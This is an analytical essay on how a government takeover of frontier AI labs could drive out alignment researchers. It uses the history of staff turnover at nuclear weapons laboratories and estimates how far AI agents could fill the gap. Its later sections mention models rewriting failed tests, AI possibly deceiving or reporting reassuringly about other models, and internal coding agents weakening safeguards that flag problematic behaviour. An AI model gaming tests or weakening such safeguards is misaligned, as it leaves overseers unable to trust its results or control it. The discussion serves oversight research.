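Safety researchers were leaving frontier labs long before the Pentagon dispute. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had struggled to get compute, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that safety had come second to new products, and he joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work.

In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Despite its name, the team of six or seven people mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, and OpenAI moved them to other jobs. The closure of an alignment team therefore doesn't always mean that alignment researchers have left.

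Two resignations in autumn 2026 were about trust in the companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

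None of these people left because of a government, so their departures cannot show how many would leave after a takeover. They do show that some turnover is normal, so anyone counting resignations after a takeover would have to subtract the people who would have left anyway. They also show which working conditions make safety researchers leave. A government that took compute away from the alignment team, or ignored its reports, would repeat what drove out Leike. It might persuade some researchers to stay by supplying more compute and listening to them.

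An unhappy researcher can usually move to another lab and continue the same research, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic, because California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. This would still be possible if the government took over one company. But if it merged all the American frontier labs into one project, anyone who left would have to go to a university or a non-profit, move abroad, or change fields. Fewer people might resign then, but each one who did would be a greater loss, because that person could no longer study the newest models anywhere in the country.

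If many safety-minded researchers followed Bengio's appeal before a takeover, the government would take over labs with smaller alignment teams. It could also try to hire from a larger group of experienced people outside the companies.

### What would pull researchers each way

Pay would push many people out. Lab employees receive much of their income as shares, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. A project run by a contractor could pay more, but it could hardly offer shares in a company whose value might multiply. jhallard estimates that a surprising number of core researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They can afford to take a government salary if they believe in the project, or to resign if they don't. Recent recruits who came partly for the money have stronger financial reasons to leave.

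Objections to military work would depend on what the project did. The employees who protested in 2026 mostly opposed particular uses, and some accepted much other national security work. Anthropic, for example, placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, according to The Cairo Review. A takeover aimed at securing models and testing them for dangerous abilities would probably lose fewer people than one that began by asking for autonomous weapons. But the researchers would have to believe that the aim would not change. Turner and Liguori both joined DeepMind before Google signed its Pentagon contract, and their resignations show that a change of direction can lead people to leave a lab where they had been content to work.

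Fear of being shut out could keep some researchers from resigning. Someone who left a classified project would immediately lose access to its models and might never regain it. An alignment researcher who expected the next model to be the dangerous one would have an unusually strong reason to stay, even under managers they distrusted. Staying would also let them object from inside, although doing so has risks. Liguori said people at Google feared reprisals and felt watched. Google told the BBC that it gives employees safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation.

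Many alignment researchers also feel a sense of calling, which makes it hard to predict what they would do. A person who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone might resign to avoid helping build it, or might stay because somebody has to check it. Coxon and Bengio reached the first conclusion. Leike left one frontier lab for another, so the objection was to how OpenAI was doing the work, not to the work itself. A takeover would make all of them reconsider, and people with nearly identical views about the danger could make opposite choices.

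### What a state can do to hold people

Employers already limit what people can do after they leave. Liguori told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticizing Google for the rest of her life. In 2024 OpenAI threatened in its exit papers that departing employees would lose shares they had already earned if they did not promise never to disparage the company. It withdrew the threat after the news site Vox exposed it. Terms like these may silence people more often than they keep them from leaving. A government that bought a lab could use money to retain people more directly, by spreading the payment for employees' shares over several years and paying only those who stayed.

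Foreign researchers are easier to pressure. Someone in the United States on an H-1B work visa who quits generally has 60 days to find a new employer, change status or leave the country. jhallard suggests that officials could speed up visa renewals for staff at favoured labs and slow them for others. That might keep a British or Indian researcher in a job for a while, unless the government had already excluded them from the work for being foreign.

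In March 2025 The Information reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had stopped some employees from travelling abroad freely and that its parent company, High-Flyer, was holding their passports. The restrictions were reportedly meant to prevent leaks. They make it difficult for researchers to take knowledge to a foreign competitor, but an unhappy researcher could presumably still resign and join another lab in China.

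In his 2024 essays forecasting an American AI project, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected that proper security would eventually require constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. He was concerned about spies and wanted more protection than any private company could achieve. American law would make such restrictions hard to impose on people who had not agreed to them. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, though courts have made an exception for military conscription. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize defence contracts, but that power explicitly excludes contracts of employment. The government could therefore order Anthropic to deliver a model and still be unable to order any particular researcher to build it. A researcher could, however, agree to restrictions on travel and future jobs as a condition of joining.

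Even a researcher who cannot leave may not do good work. In jhallard's scenario, coercion first causes a slowdown that officials do not notice. People stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and retraining the model takes twice as long as usual. New managers can punish a researcher for missing a deadline, but making that researcher care about a strange result at the end of the day is much harder.

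This problem is worse for alignment work than for most other research. If a team is asked to make a model better at writing software, officials can test whether the software works. But if the team is asked whether a model is hiding dangerous behaviour, a careless researcher who stopped after one test and a careful one who tried a dozen different tests may both report that they found nothing. To tell them apart, the government would need another researcher who was willing to do the job properly.

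Employees could lose some of this bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the research. jhallard thinks a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is very hard to coerce, while one that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research process would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. A government might therefore wait until labs need fewer people. The Cairo Review essay predicts that if employees revolted against defence work, officials would look for legal powers to get what they wanted, so a successful protest in the meantime might bring a takeover closer.

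### Would the most cautious leave first?

Resignations might change the mix of people on a team as well as its size. Suppose that 20 of the 60 team members in the vetting example are unusually cautious, meaning they would argue for delaying a model on evidence that the other 40 would accept. If half of the cautious members and a tenth of the others leave after a takeover, the team loses 14 people, a little under a quarter of its staff. The cautious members' share of the team falls from a third (20 of 60) to just over a fifth (10 of 46). To restore the old balance, the government would have to find 10 equally cautious people among its 14 replacements. These numbers are invented, and they show only that a team can lose a modest share of its staff but a much larger share of the people who hold a particular view.

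The result depends on the assumption that cautious people are five times as likely as others to leave, and the evidence for that is mixed. The assumption fits Turner, who worked on AI safety, and Kirsch, who worried about superintelligence as well as weapons. It fits less well with Liguori, who was not mainly concerned with future catastrophes, and Kalinowski, who worked on hardware. The protests of 2026 may have identified people who object to certain uses of AI by the state, a group that only partly overlaps with those who would insist on one more test before release. The most cautious researchers also have the strongest reason to fear being shut out. If many of the people who joined for their shares left, the remaining staff might even care more about safety on average than the original team did.

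A takeover could also attract people who have always avoided the companies. Some researchers will not work for a business that profits from releasing models quickly, but might work for a public project that could take its time. There are precedents. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, joined the American government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British one. OpenAI began as a non-profit and recruited some of the field's leading researchers without offering shares. But the two government institutes mainly tested other people's models and had no part in building weapons, so someone who was happy to work there might refuse to join a military project.

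Recruitment would therefore depend on what the government said the project was for and whether researchers believed it. A national effort with a public commitment to safety and real authority for its alignment team might attract the people Bengio was addressing. A project that researchers saw mainly as a race with China would attract others, including some who were excellent at alignment research but less willing to slow down. Replacements would also arrive late, because an employee can usually resign with two weeks' notice, while a newcomer to classified work may wait most of a year for a clearance. Even if the government eventually hired as many cautious researchers as it had lost, it might have to make its first decisions about a new model before they could start.

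## Staff losses when control of weapons laboratories changed hands

Nuclear weapons laboratories have changed hands several times and, like frontier AI labs, depend on specialists who do sensitive work and take years to replace. Their staff losses may indicate how many AI researchers would leave if their lab changed hands, which the protests of 2026 do little to show. In three American cases, losses ranged from a few per cent of the staff to more than three quarters of one important group. But a war had just ended in one case and a budget had just shrunk in another, so the change of control caused only part of the losses.

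### Los Alamos, 1945 to 1947

The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs for the US Army's Manhattan Project. The University of California employed the civilian staff under contract. In January 1947 the Army handed the laboratory to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the university stayed on as contractor.

Most of the staff losses at Los Alamos came before that handover. The staff fell from a wartime peak of 3,000 to close to 1,000 by October 1945, two months after Japan surrendered, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history from the laboratory itself. Norris Bradbury, who became director that month, later put the number of employees at 1,200 in 1946 and 3,000 in 1954, in a statement reprinted in *Los Alamos Science* (1983).

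The fall of two thirds was in line with Bradbury's plan for a laboratory about a third of its wartime size. Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, count about 1,600 young scientists and technicians in Army uniform who were due for discharge. They lived in barracks, and the civilians who replaced them would need family houses that Los Alamos did not have. Most of the soldiers lost interest in the work when the war ended and wanted to go home. The machine shops had employed up to 120 of them. By August 1946 all had left the Army detachment there, and only about 30 had come back to their old jobs as civilians, while the rest had stayed only as long as military service required.

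The theoretical physicists are a better comparison for an alignment team, because the laboratory badly wanted to keep them. According to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a history of the postwar weapons programme, the theoretical division had 35 senior staff in 1945 and eight in 1946, a fall of 77%. Mark (1974), in *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950*, counts 12 theorists at the end of 1947, 14 a year later, 22 in 1949 and 35 in 1950. Three of the eight in 1946 had arrived since July, so at most five had been there continuously since the war. The group took about four years to regain its wartime size, mostly with new people.

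All eight heads of the wartime technical divisions at Los Alamos, including Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi, left between November 1945 and February 1946. Nearly all of their successors had long experience at the laboratory, and many had already held senior jobs in the divisions they took over.

Truslow and Smith describe many reasons for leaving. Senior scientists were on leave from universities, which were rebuilding their departments and offering more money. Graduate students wanted to finish their degrees. Wartime pay controls still applied to the laboratory, and officials took so long to approve a rise that it was no longer enough by the time it arrived. Staff also disagreed about the laboratory's postwar purpose. One group, led by a very senior colleague, wanted to abandon the laboratory and leave it as a monument, while others wanted it to do only peaceful research. Many resented the way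 the Army ran the town, and more decided to leave after a severe water shortage in the winter of 1945–46. Those who stayed liked the work, thought the country needed it, felt loyal to the laboratory or loved the mountains.

Few of these reasons involved the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress did not decide who would control atomic energy until August 1946, and by then many people had decided whether to stay. Civilian control probably helped keep the rest. In November 1946 Bradbury wrote to the new commission that the laboratory would not keep or attract enough good people if the Army continued to run it. The commission made stabilizing Los Alamos its first priority.

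Bradbury had already put pressure on staff who were undecided about staying. The laboratory used to pay for employees' journeys home whenever they chose to leave. In May 1946 it announced that it would stop paying in September, and people who had been putting off the decision made up their minds. The laboratory became smaller, but Bradbury finally knew which staff he could rely on.

The shortage of staff slowed the work. Robert Osborne, a former weapons designer, blamed it for pushing a series of bomb tests back from 1947 to 1948, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*. The theorists completed one of their large punched-card calculations in 1946 and two in 1947. Some of those who had left came back as consultants, which reduced the loss. Fermi spent about six weeks at Los Alamos in most years, and the mathematician John von Neumann about two months. A national AI project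 could make similar arrangements with alignment researchers who refused to join full time, if it gave them access to its current models.

In January 1946 the laboratory also abolished its own safety engineer post and made the Army's safety engineer responsible for both the town and the technical areas. Some divisions' safety committees lost interest and gradually fell apart. Working time lost to injuries rose from 2.49 days per 1,000 hours worked in 1945 to 8.23 in 1946, although the number of injuries per hour barely changed. A single death can account for much of such a figure. Louis Slotin died in May 1946 after a nuclear experiment went wrong, but Harry Daghlian had suffered a similar fatal accident in August 1945, before the reorganization. The merger of the two safety offices may therefore not have caused the increase. Still, the laboratory took eleven months to appoint its own safety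 engineer again.

### Rotblat and the Franck report

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Historians generally regard him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience before the bombing of Japan. He later said that security officers had compiled a file wrongly accusing him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Others may have shared his doubts without knowing that he had acted on them.

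In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report urging the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it against Japan. Franck took the report to Washington. A panel of four senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, then told the government they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. Franck's group had used the proper channels but had no visible effect on the decision, and the government kept their report secret until after the war.

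Both cases call for caution with resignation figures from secret projects. An official record may list someone who left in protest as having gone home for family reasons, and colleagues who never hear of the protest cannot join it. The employees who signed open letters in 2026 could exchange views with people at a rival company and talk to reporters, both of which classification would have greatly restricted.

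### Los Alamos under a new contractor, 2006

The University of California ran Los Alamos for about six decades. After a series of security and safety problems, the Energy Department put the contract out to bid, and in June 2006 a new company, Los Alamos National Security, took over. The university, a partner in the company, kept running the science programmes, while the engineering firm Bechtel took charge of daily management, according to Physics Today's *LANL has new boss* (2006). The government already controlled the laboratory's mission, so the main change for most staff was their employer.

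Officials tried to prevent an exodus. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, required the company to hire every current employee except certain senior managers, with pay and benefits "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. By the middle of May about 95% of employees had responded to their job offers (Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006)). A response could be a refusal, but pension records also suggest that most people stayed. The University of California recorded 6,532 active members who chose to move from its pension plan to the new company's. This probably undercounts those who took the new jobs, because some may have joined the company without moving the pension they had already earned.

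Retirements had risen while companies were still preparing their bids. In 2005 the student newspaper Daily Nexus reported that 178 employees had declared their retirement that fiscal year and that another 298 retirements were pending. About 3% of the workforce had retired in each of the two previous years. If all the pending retirements went ahead, the total would be about 6% of the workforce and 90% higher than the year before.

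The prospect of a new employer cannot explain all of that increase. George Nanos, a retired vice admiral, had spent two years as director trying to "drain the swamp" of financial and management problems. Rankin reported in *Los Alamos scientists face future* that many scientists disliked his methods and celebrated when he resigned in May 2005. Some might have retired early whoever held the contract. The bidding therefore raised the retirement rate by at most roughly three percentage points that year. That figure excludes younger people who resigned to take other jobs.

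Several months after the new company took over, the American Physical Society described low morale and continuing security and budget problems. In September 2006 the director told staff that employee benefits, taxes and the management fee could add about $175 million to costs (Los Alamos National Laboratory (2006)). In 2008, 431 employees accepted an offer to leave voluntarily, equal to a little under 6% of the 7,585 permanent employees the laboratory had in 2012, according to ENR's *Los Alamos reduces workforce in wake of plutonium project hold*. By 2012 the laboratory had grown again, and a new round of departures was expected to return it to its 2008 total of 11,271, including students and temporary staff.

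### Livermore's job cuts, 2007 and 2008

A new contractor took over Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California on 1 October 2007 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *2008 LLNL Highlight Accomplishments*, 2008). The university and Bechtel were partners in this company too, but Livermore lost a much larger share of its staff. It had 8,057 employees in October 2006 and 7,104 in March 2008 (Mason, *Layoffs Likely at Livermore Lab*, 2008). After further layoffs that spring, it expected to have about 6,600, which is 18% fewer than in October 2006 (*More than 500 to be laid off from Livermore Lab*, 2008).

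Of the 953 jobs that had gone by March, 450 were held by supplemental labourers and employees on fixed-term contracts. Another 215 were held by permanent employees who took severance packages, far fewer than the 750 that managers wanted. The remaining 288 departures, 3.6% of the original workforce over 17 months, were probably mostly ordinary retirements and resignations. Even if all 288 people left because of the new contractor, they and the 215 who took severance make up only about 6% of the original staff.

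Many of those who stayed were unhappy. A person interviewed by The UCSD Guardian (2008) said that most people at the laboratories disliked the change because of its effects on pensions, health care and perceptions of intellectual freedom. More people were unhappy than left voluntarily, much as there were more signatures than resignations in 2026. Weapons scientists had few other places to do the same work.

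The UCSD Guardian reported that the laboratory dismissed another 440 employees in May and planned to let 100 temporary and flexible-term staff go in June. Before the May dismissals, it had to send legal warnings to about 3,200 people who might lose their jobs (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Miller announces next step workforce restructuring*). Most of them kept their jobs. At an AI lab, thousands of such warnings would give competitors a good opportunity to recruit, and the people with the best offers might leave before managers had decided whom to keep.

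The change of contractor contributed to the cuts by making the laboratory more expensive to run. Livermore's director, George Miller, told a Senate subcommittee that the university had been tax-exempt, while the new company had to pay taxes and had higher medical and pension costs. Together with inflation, these costs added $200 million, Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily. Congress had also reduced the laboratory's budget by $100 million. The laboratory was short of money to pay the people who wanted to stay, so better retention offers would not have made up the shortfall.

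A government taking over an AI lab would face different costs but could underestimate them in the same way, for example by overlooking the cost of replacing employees' shares. Managers who then had to save money might first consider cutting teams that do not build the next model. Livermore had chosen to become smaller, so its later headcount would be a poor measure of how long it took to recover.

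### The Atomic Weapons Establishment, 2021

Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Private contractors ran it for the government from 1993, the last being a consortium led by the American defence company Lockheed Martin, according to Civil Service World's *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology* (2020). On 1 July 2021 the Ministry of Defence took full ownership of the operating company, AWE plc, and made it a public body, according to Defence Secretary Wallace's statement to Parliament, *Atomic Weapons Establishment* (2021).

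The Ministry of Defence kept the company but changed who controlled it. A new chair and board took over the oversight that the private shareholders had provided (UKGI's *Atomic Weapons Establishment*). In May, before the transfer, nuclear inspectors spent three days examining whether the site was ready for its new owner (Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Leadership and Management for Safety inspection for the transition of AWE plc* (2021)). Unlike Livermore, AWE did not face a sudden budget cut, and the ministry paid £994 million under the management contract in 2019–20 and £984 million in 2020–21.

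Even this fairly orderly transfer angered staff representatives. The trade union Prospect called it "a shambles from start to finish" and said that AWE had failed to engage properly with its workforce (Prospect's *Transfer of AWE back into public ownership has been a shambles* (2021)). That complaint about consultation does not establish that many people left. A steady headcount would not prove that staff stayed, either, because recruitment for the replacement warhead the government announced in 2020 (AWE's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022)) could hide resignations. AWE is useful evidence about how a state can take back a laboratory, but it does not give a reliable rate of staff loss or recovery time.

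### How closely an AI lab would resemble these cases

The takeover of AWE is the closest in legal form to a takeover of an AI lab, because the state became the owner of an existing company. But AWE's employees already made warheads for the government and continued to do so. A takeover of Anthropic or OpenAI could give researchers a new purpose as well as a new owner. Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 is a better comparison in that respect, because its scientists did not know what the laboratory would do next, and other employers were competing to hire them.

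The weapons laboratories lost few staff in 2006 and 2007, but their employees had already accepted secret work for the state. Anyone who strongly objected to it had probably never applied. Alignment researchers at a private lab have not accepted such work, so more of them might refuse it. They also have more employers to choose from, at least while some frontier labs remain outside government control. Both differences suggest an AI lab would lose more people than Los Alamos did in 2006.

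An AI lab taken over by the government might lose a smaller share of its staff than Los Alamos did after the war. Many people had gone to Los Alamos only for the war, and some were soldiers who could not leave until the Army discharged them. An AI lab's staff would not all have university posts to return to, nor would they live in barracks on a remote mesa.

Los Alamos also had time to rebuild. The Soviet Union did not test an atomic bomb until August 1949, four years after the war ended, and the laboratory still had only 22 theorists at the end of that year. A national AI project with a lead of a few months could not wait that long.

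Applied to the invented alignment team of 60, the American figures give very different results.

| Case | Who left | Share lost | Equivalent in a team of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 2005 | Retirements, declared and pending | About 6%, against a usual 3% | 4 |
| Livermore, October 2006 to March 2008 | Severance and probable ordinary departures | About 6% | 4 |
| Livermore, October 2006 to mid-2008 | Everyone, including people dismissed | 18% | 11 |
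| Los Alamos, 1945 | All staff, including soldiers | About two thirds | 40 |
| Los Alamos, 1945 to 1946 | Senior theorists | 77% | 46 |

Staff losses in these cases therefore ranged from about 6% to 77% over roughly one to two years. This range is too wide to use as a forecast, and the low figures are closer to a minimum for an AI lab than to a best guess. A government might keep losses near the low figures if it guaranteed jobs and pay, left the research alone and settled these terms before announcing the takeover. If it announced a merger and then spent a year deciding who would run the merged organization, while other employers made offers, it could lose most of the team before the new management arrived.

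## What is lost when people go, and how far AI systems could carry on the work

A government that took over a frontier lab would get almost everything stored on the lab's computers: the model weights, training code and data, saved checkpoints, and years of logs, test results and internal messages. Copying all of it might take a few days. If those files held everything the alignment team knew, the government could make up for losing half the team to vetting or resignation by hiring replacements and giving them time to read the files.

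A team doesn't record everything it knows, and only its members can interpret some of the records. AI systems could make up for part of this loss, since they already do a growing share of the labs' research and a state that seized the weights would also get their labour.

### What the files leave out

In the earlier example of a model that rewrote failed tests, the records would show that the cheating disappeared after the team changed the grader. They might not show that two of the researchers never trusted the result, because a similar fix a year before had only appeared to work. A newcomer reading the records would probably conclude the team had solved the problem.

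Failures are easy to lose in this way because people mostly write up what worked. Labs do turn some of them into permanent tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a long-running model in limited internal use failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. If researchers left after a takeover, the lab would keep those evaluations but lose the researchers' suspicion that a set of tests is missing something, which leads them to look beyond it.

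Working relationships are even harder to hand over, because they depend on knowledge that isn't in an organization chart. A researcher who sees something odd in a training log knows which engineer to ask, and the engineer knows from experience whether that researcher tends to raise false alarms.

The former lab engineer jhallard thinks much of a lab's most valuable intellectual property is this kind of know-how, which "can't be seized and transferred". There is no settled recipe for a frontier model. Experiments sometimes produce excellent results for reasons nobody can explain, and a training run that seems ordinary can produce poor results that take painstaking work to diagnose. Expertise is also split among specialists in areas such as model architecture, numerical stability and alignment, who cannot easily do each other's jobs. When a few senior people leave, their colleagues have to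 take over fragile systems they did not build, and managers spend weeks reorganizing.

jhallard's main example is Meta, which hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up with the top American labs by early 2026. Meta had the money, the computers and many of the right people, so jhallard infers that a team's success also depends on how its members work together. One company's experience can't prove that, since Meta may have had other problems. Still, a government that merged several labs would be trying something similar, with less freedom to set pay.

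The files would also lose value quickly. In jhallard's scenario, a model the government obtains by force falls behind the best commercial systems within three months. Old weights would remain useful for many purposes, but the state would need people who understood how the lab had made the last model in order to make and test the next one.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people cannot fully write down. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, contrast it with explicit knowledge, which documents and computer files can store and pass on. In a 1995 article, they argued that nuclear weapons designers rely so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could, in a qualified sense, "uninvent" the bomb. If every designer retired without training a successor, the drawings would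 survive, but a country that wanted a bomb again would have to rediscover much of how to make one.

Their evidence came from designers' recollections and from the way the weapons spread. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet it took until 1949 to test a close copy. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war but did not test its own bomb until 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and make plutonium, so missing know-how can explain only part of the delay.

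An American experiment in the 1960s, however, suggests that capable newcomers can work out a great deal for themselves. The laboratory at Livermore chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified information. They managed it on paper, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. But they never had to build the bomb, so they never had to find out why a real one didn't work, which is the kind of problem alignment researchers spend much of their time on.

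### The trouble with Fogbank

Lost knowledge hampered American officials when they tried to remake Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 submarine warhead. The nuclear weapons complex had made it in the 1980s, kept few records of the process, and shut the production line in the 1990s. By 2000, when a programme to refurbish the warheads began, almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

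The National Nuclear Security Administration foresaw the danger and allowed two years to relearn the process. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, but the plant started about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches had problems. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The overrun was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the idle assembly plant ready.

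The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the same audit as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise, and it has a good case. The agency had a small pilot plant where staff could have practised, but for a time it moved the money to other warheads. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over construction of the new plant, and GAO noted that the plant's one-year delay matched the programme's almost exactly. Even so, the agency needed those two years only because the people who knew the process had gone. Good managers might have absorbed that loss, but the agency's managers made it worse. In 2000 they had dropped the idea of a substitute material, partly because they had made Fogbank before and were sure they could do it again.

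Keeping the old staff might not have been enough, either. In 2009 Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained that Fogbank needed an impurity that the original process had left in one of the ingredients and the modern process removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down.

Something similar could happen to an alignment team. A training method might keep a model honest partly because of a quirk in the data, and a new team that tidied the data would remove the quirk without realizing it. The original researchers might not be able to explain the effect, but they would at least remember that cleaning the data had caused problems before.

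### What AI systems can already do

Some of the departed researchers' work would continue without them. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its AI agents, working without human help, completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

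Success depended more on the type of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents.

Agents also need human help with many of the tasks they finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose which results to pursue. A project that kept the agents but lost the people who steered them would therefore complete fewer of the longer tasks, at least until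 their replacements learned when to step in.

The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of this acceleration to AI.

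Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also have to take a good deal on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

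*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI must make a lab's researchers much more than twice as fast to double the lab's progress. A model's capabilities depend on the compute used to train it multiplied by the quality of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before and capabilities still advance twice as fast, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting through four to nine times as much work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, raises this to about ten times because a faster lab also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

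The same simple model gives a rough estimate of how much departures would slow research. Suppose half the researchers leave, the rest get the same AI help as before, and the compute for experiments stays the same. Labour halves, and methods improve at about 71% of the earlier pace, because the square root of one half is 0.71. This assumes that the people who leave are no better than average, which is doubtful if competitors are making offers. The estimate is also for research that makes models more capable, and alignment research might slow more.

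### Alignment research is harder to measure

OpenAI's published figures on safety and alignment research measure staff effort in workweeks, not the success rate of agents. That effort grew 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise in any research area the company tracks, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, transfers from other work and the aftermath of a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. So a lab with some of the world's best research agents still put more people on safety after the incident. This is only weak evidence about what the agents can do, since the same staff were probably using them heavily.

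The success rates for other research suggest that agents would help an alignment team most with tasks like watching training runs for problems, which is already part of the team's job and which agents do well. They should also be good at running a known test on every new checkpoint, or searching thousands of transcripts for a kind of cheating that somebody has already described. But a researcher who asks whether a model has stopped cheating or has learned to hide it has no known answer to check the agent's work against.

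Even in ordinary programming, a good test score can mislead. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an AI agent whose code, on a small set of real software tasks, often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved enormously since then. They have also become harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which draws on METR's own evaluations.

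### Why checking is the weak point

If AI systems take over much of the alignment research, they will produce the evidence about their own safety. Suppose a lab asks its current model to find out whether the next one deceives its users, and the model reports no deception. The lab could get the same report if the next model is honest, if the current model searched badly, if it learned in training that people reward reassuring reports, or if it shares the next model's tendency to deceive.

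A hundred copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spot, so their agreement adds little to the first copy's opinion. Human researchers differ in their training and prejudices, so one of them may notice what the others overlook. Models from several companies would be more independent of one another than copies are, although they learn from much of the same text. A merged project would have several such models, while a lab that the government had isolated for secrecy might have only its own.

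OpenAI reported on 20 October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An agent could do this without a hidden plan, because weakening a safeguard that keeps interrupting its task may be the quickest way to finish. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also be able to work on alignment, but it warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that nobody can assume safety research will keep pace.

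For now, a lab needs people who can judge whether to believe an AI system's results, and those people can read only a limited amount.

### A thousand results a week

Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 alignment results a week, and 20 human reviewers can each properly check 10 of them, leaving 800 unchecked. If half the reviewers leave after a government takeover, the rest can check only 100. Adding more AI systems would not raise that number. If the government doubled the systems' output to 2,000 results, the share checked would fall from 10% to 5%.

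Suppose that AI systems can safely check the 600 routine results out of the 1,000. They might rerun the code, confirm that the reported numbers match the logs, and repeat the experiment with different settings. The reviewers spend 30 of their weekly checks on a random sample of these 600, to make sure that the AI systems are checking accurately, and the rest on the 400 difficult results.

| Situation | Results a week | Checked by AI | Difficult or other results checked by people | Unchecked |
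|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| 10 reviewers | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| 10 reviewers, twice the AI output | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 1,900 |
| 20 reviewers with AI checking | 1,000 | 600 | 170 | 230 |
| 10 reviewers with AI checking | 1,000 | 600 | 70 | 330 |

AI checking reduces the number of unchecked results far more than keeping all the reviewers would. Ten reviewers with an AI checker leave 330 results unchecked, while 20 without one leave 800. But the remaining reviewers then matter more for the 400 difficult results that the AI checker could not handle. Twenty reviewers check 170 of these, or about 43%, while ten check about 18%.

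This example depends mostly on the word "safely". If the AI checker wrongly approves 1% of the routine results, six wrong results get through each week. A random sample of 30 would contain none of them about three-quarters of the time. Within a couple of months the reviewers would probably see at least one, but they would still have to recognize it as wrong, and a lab might release a model before then.

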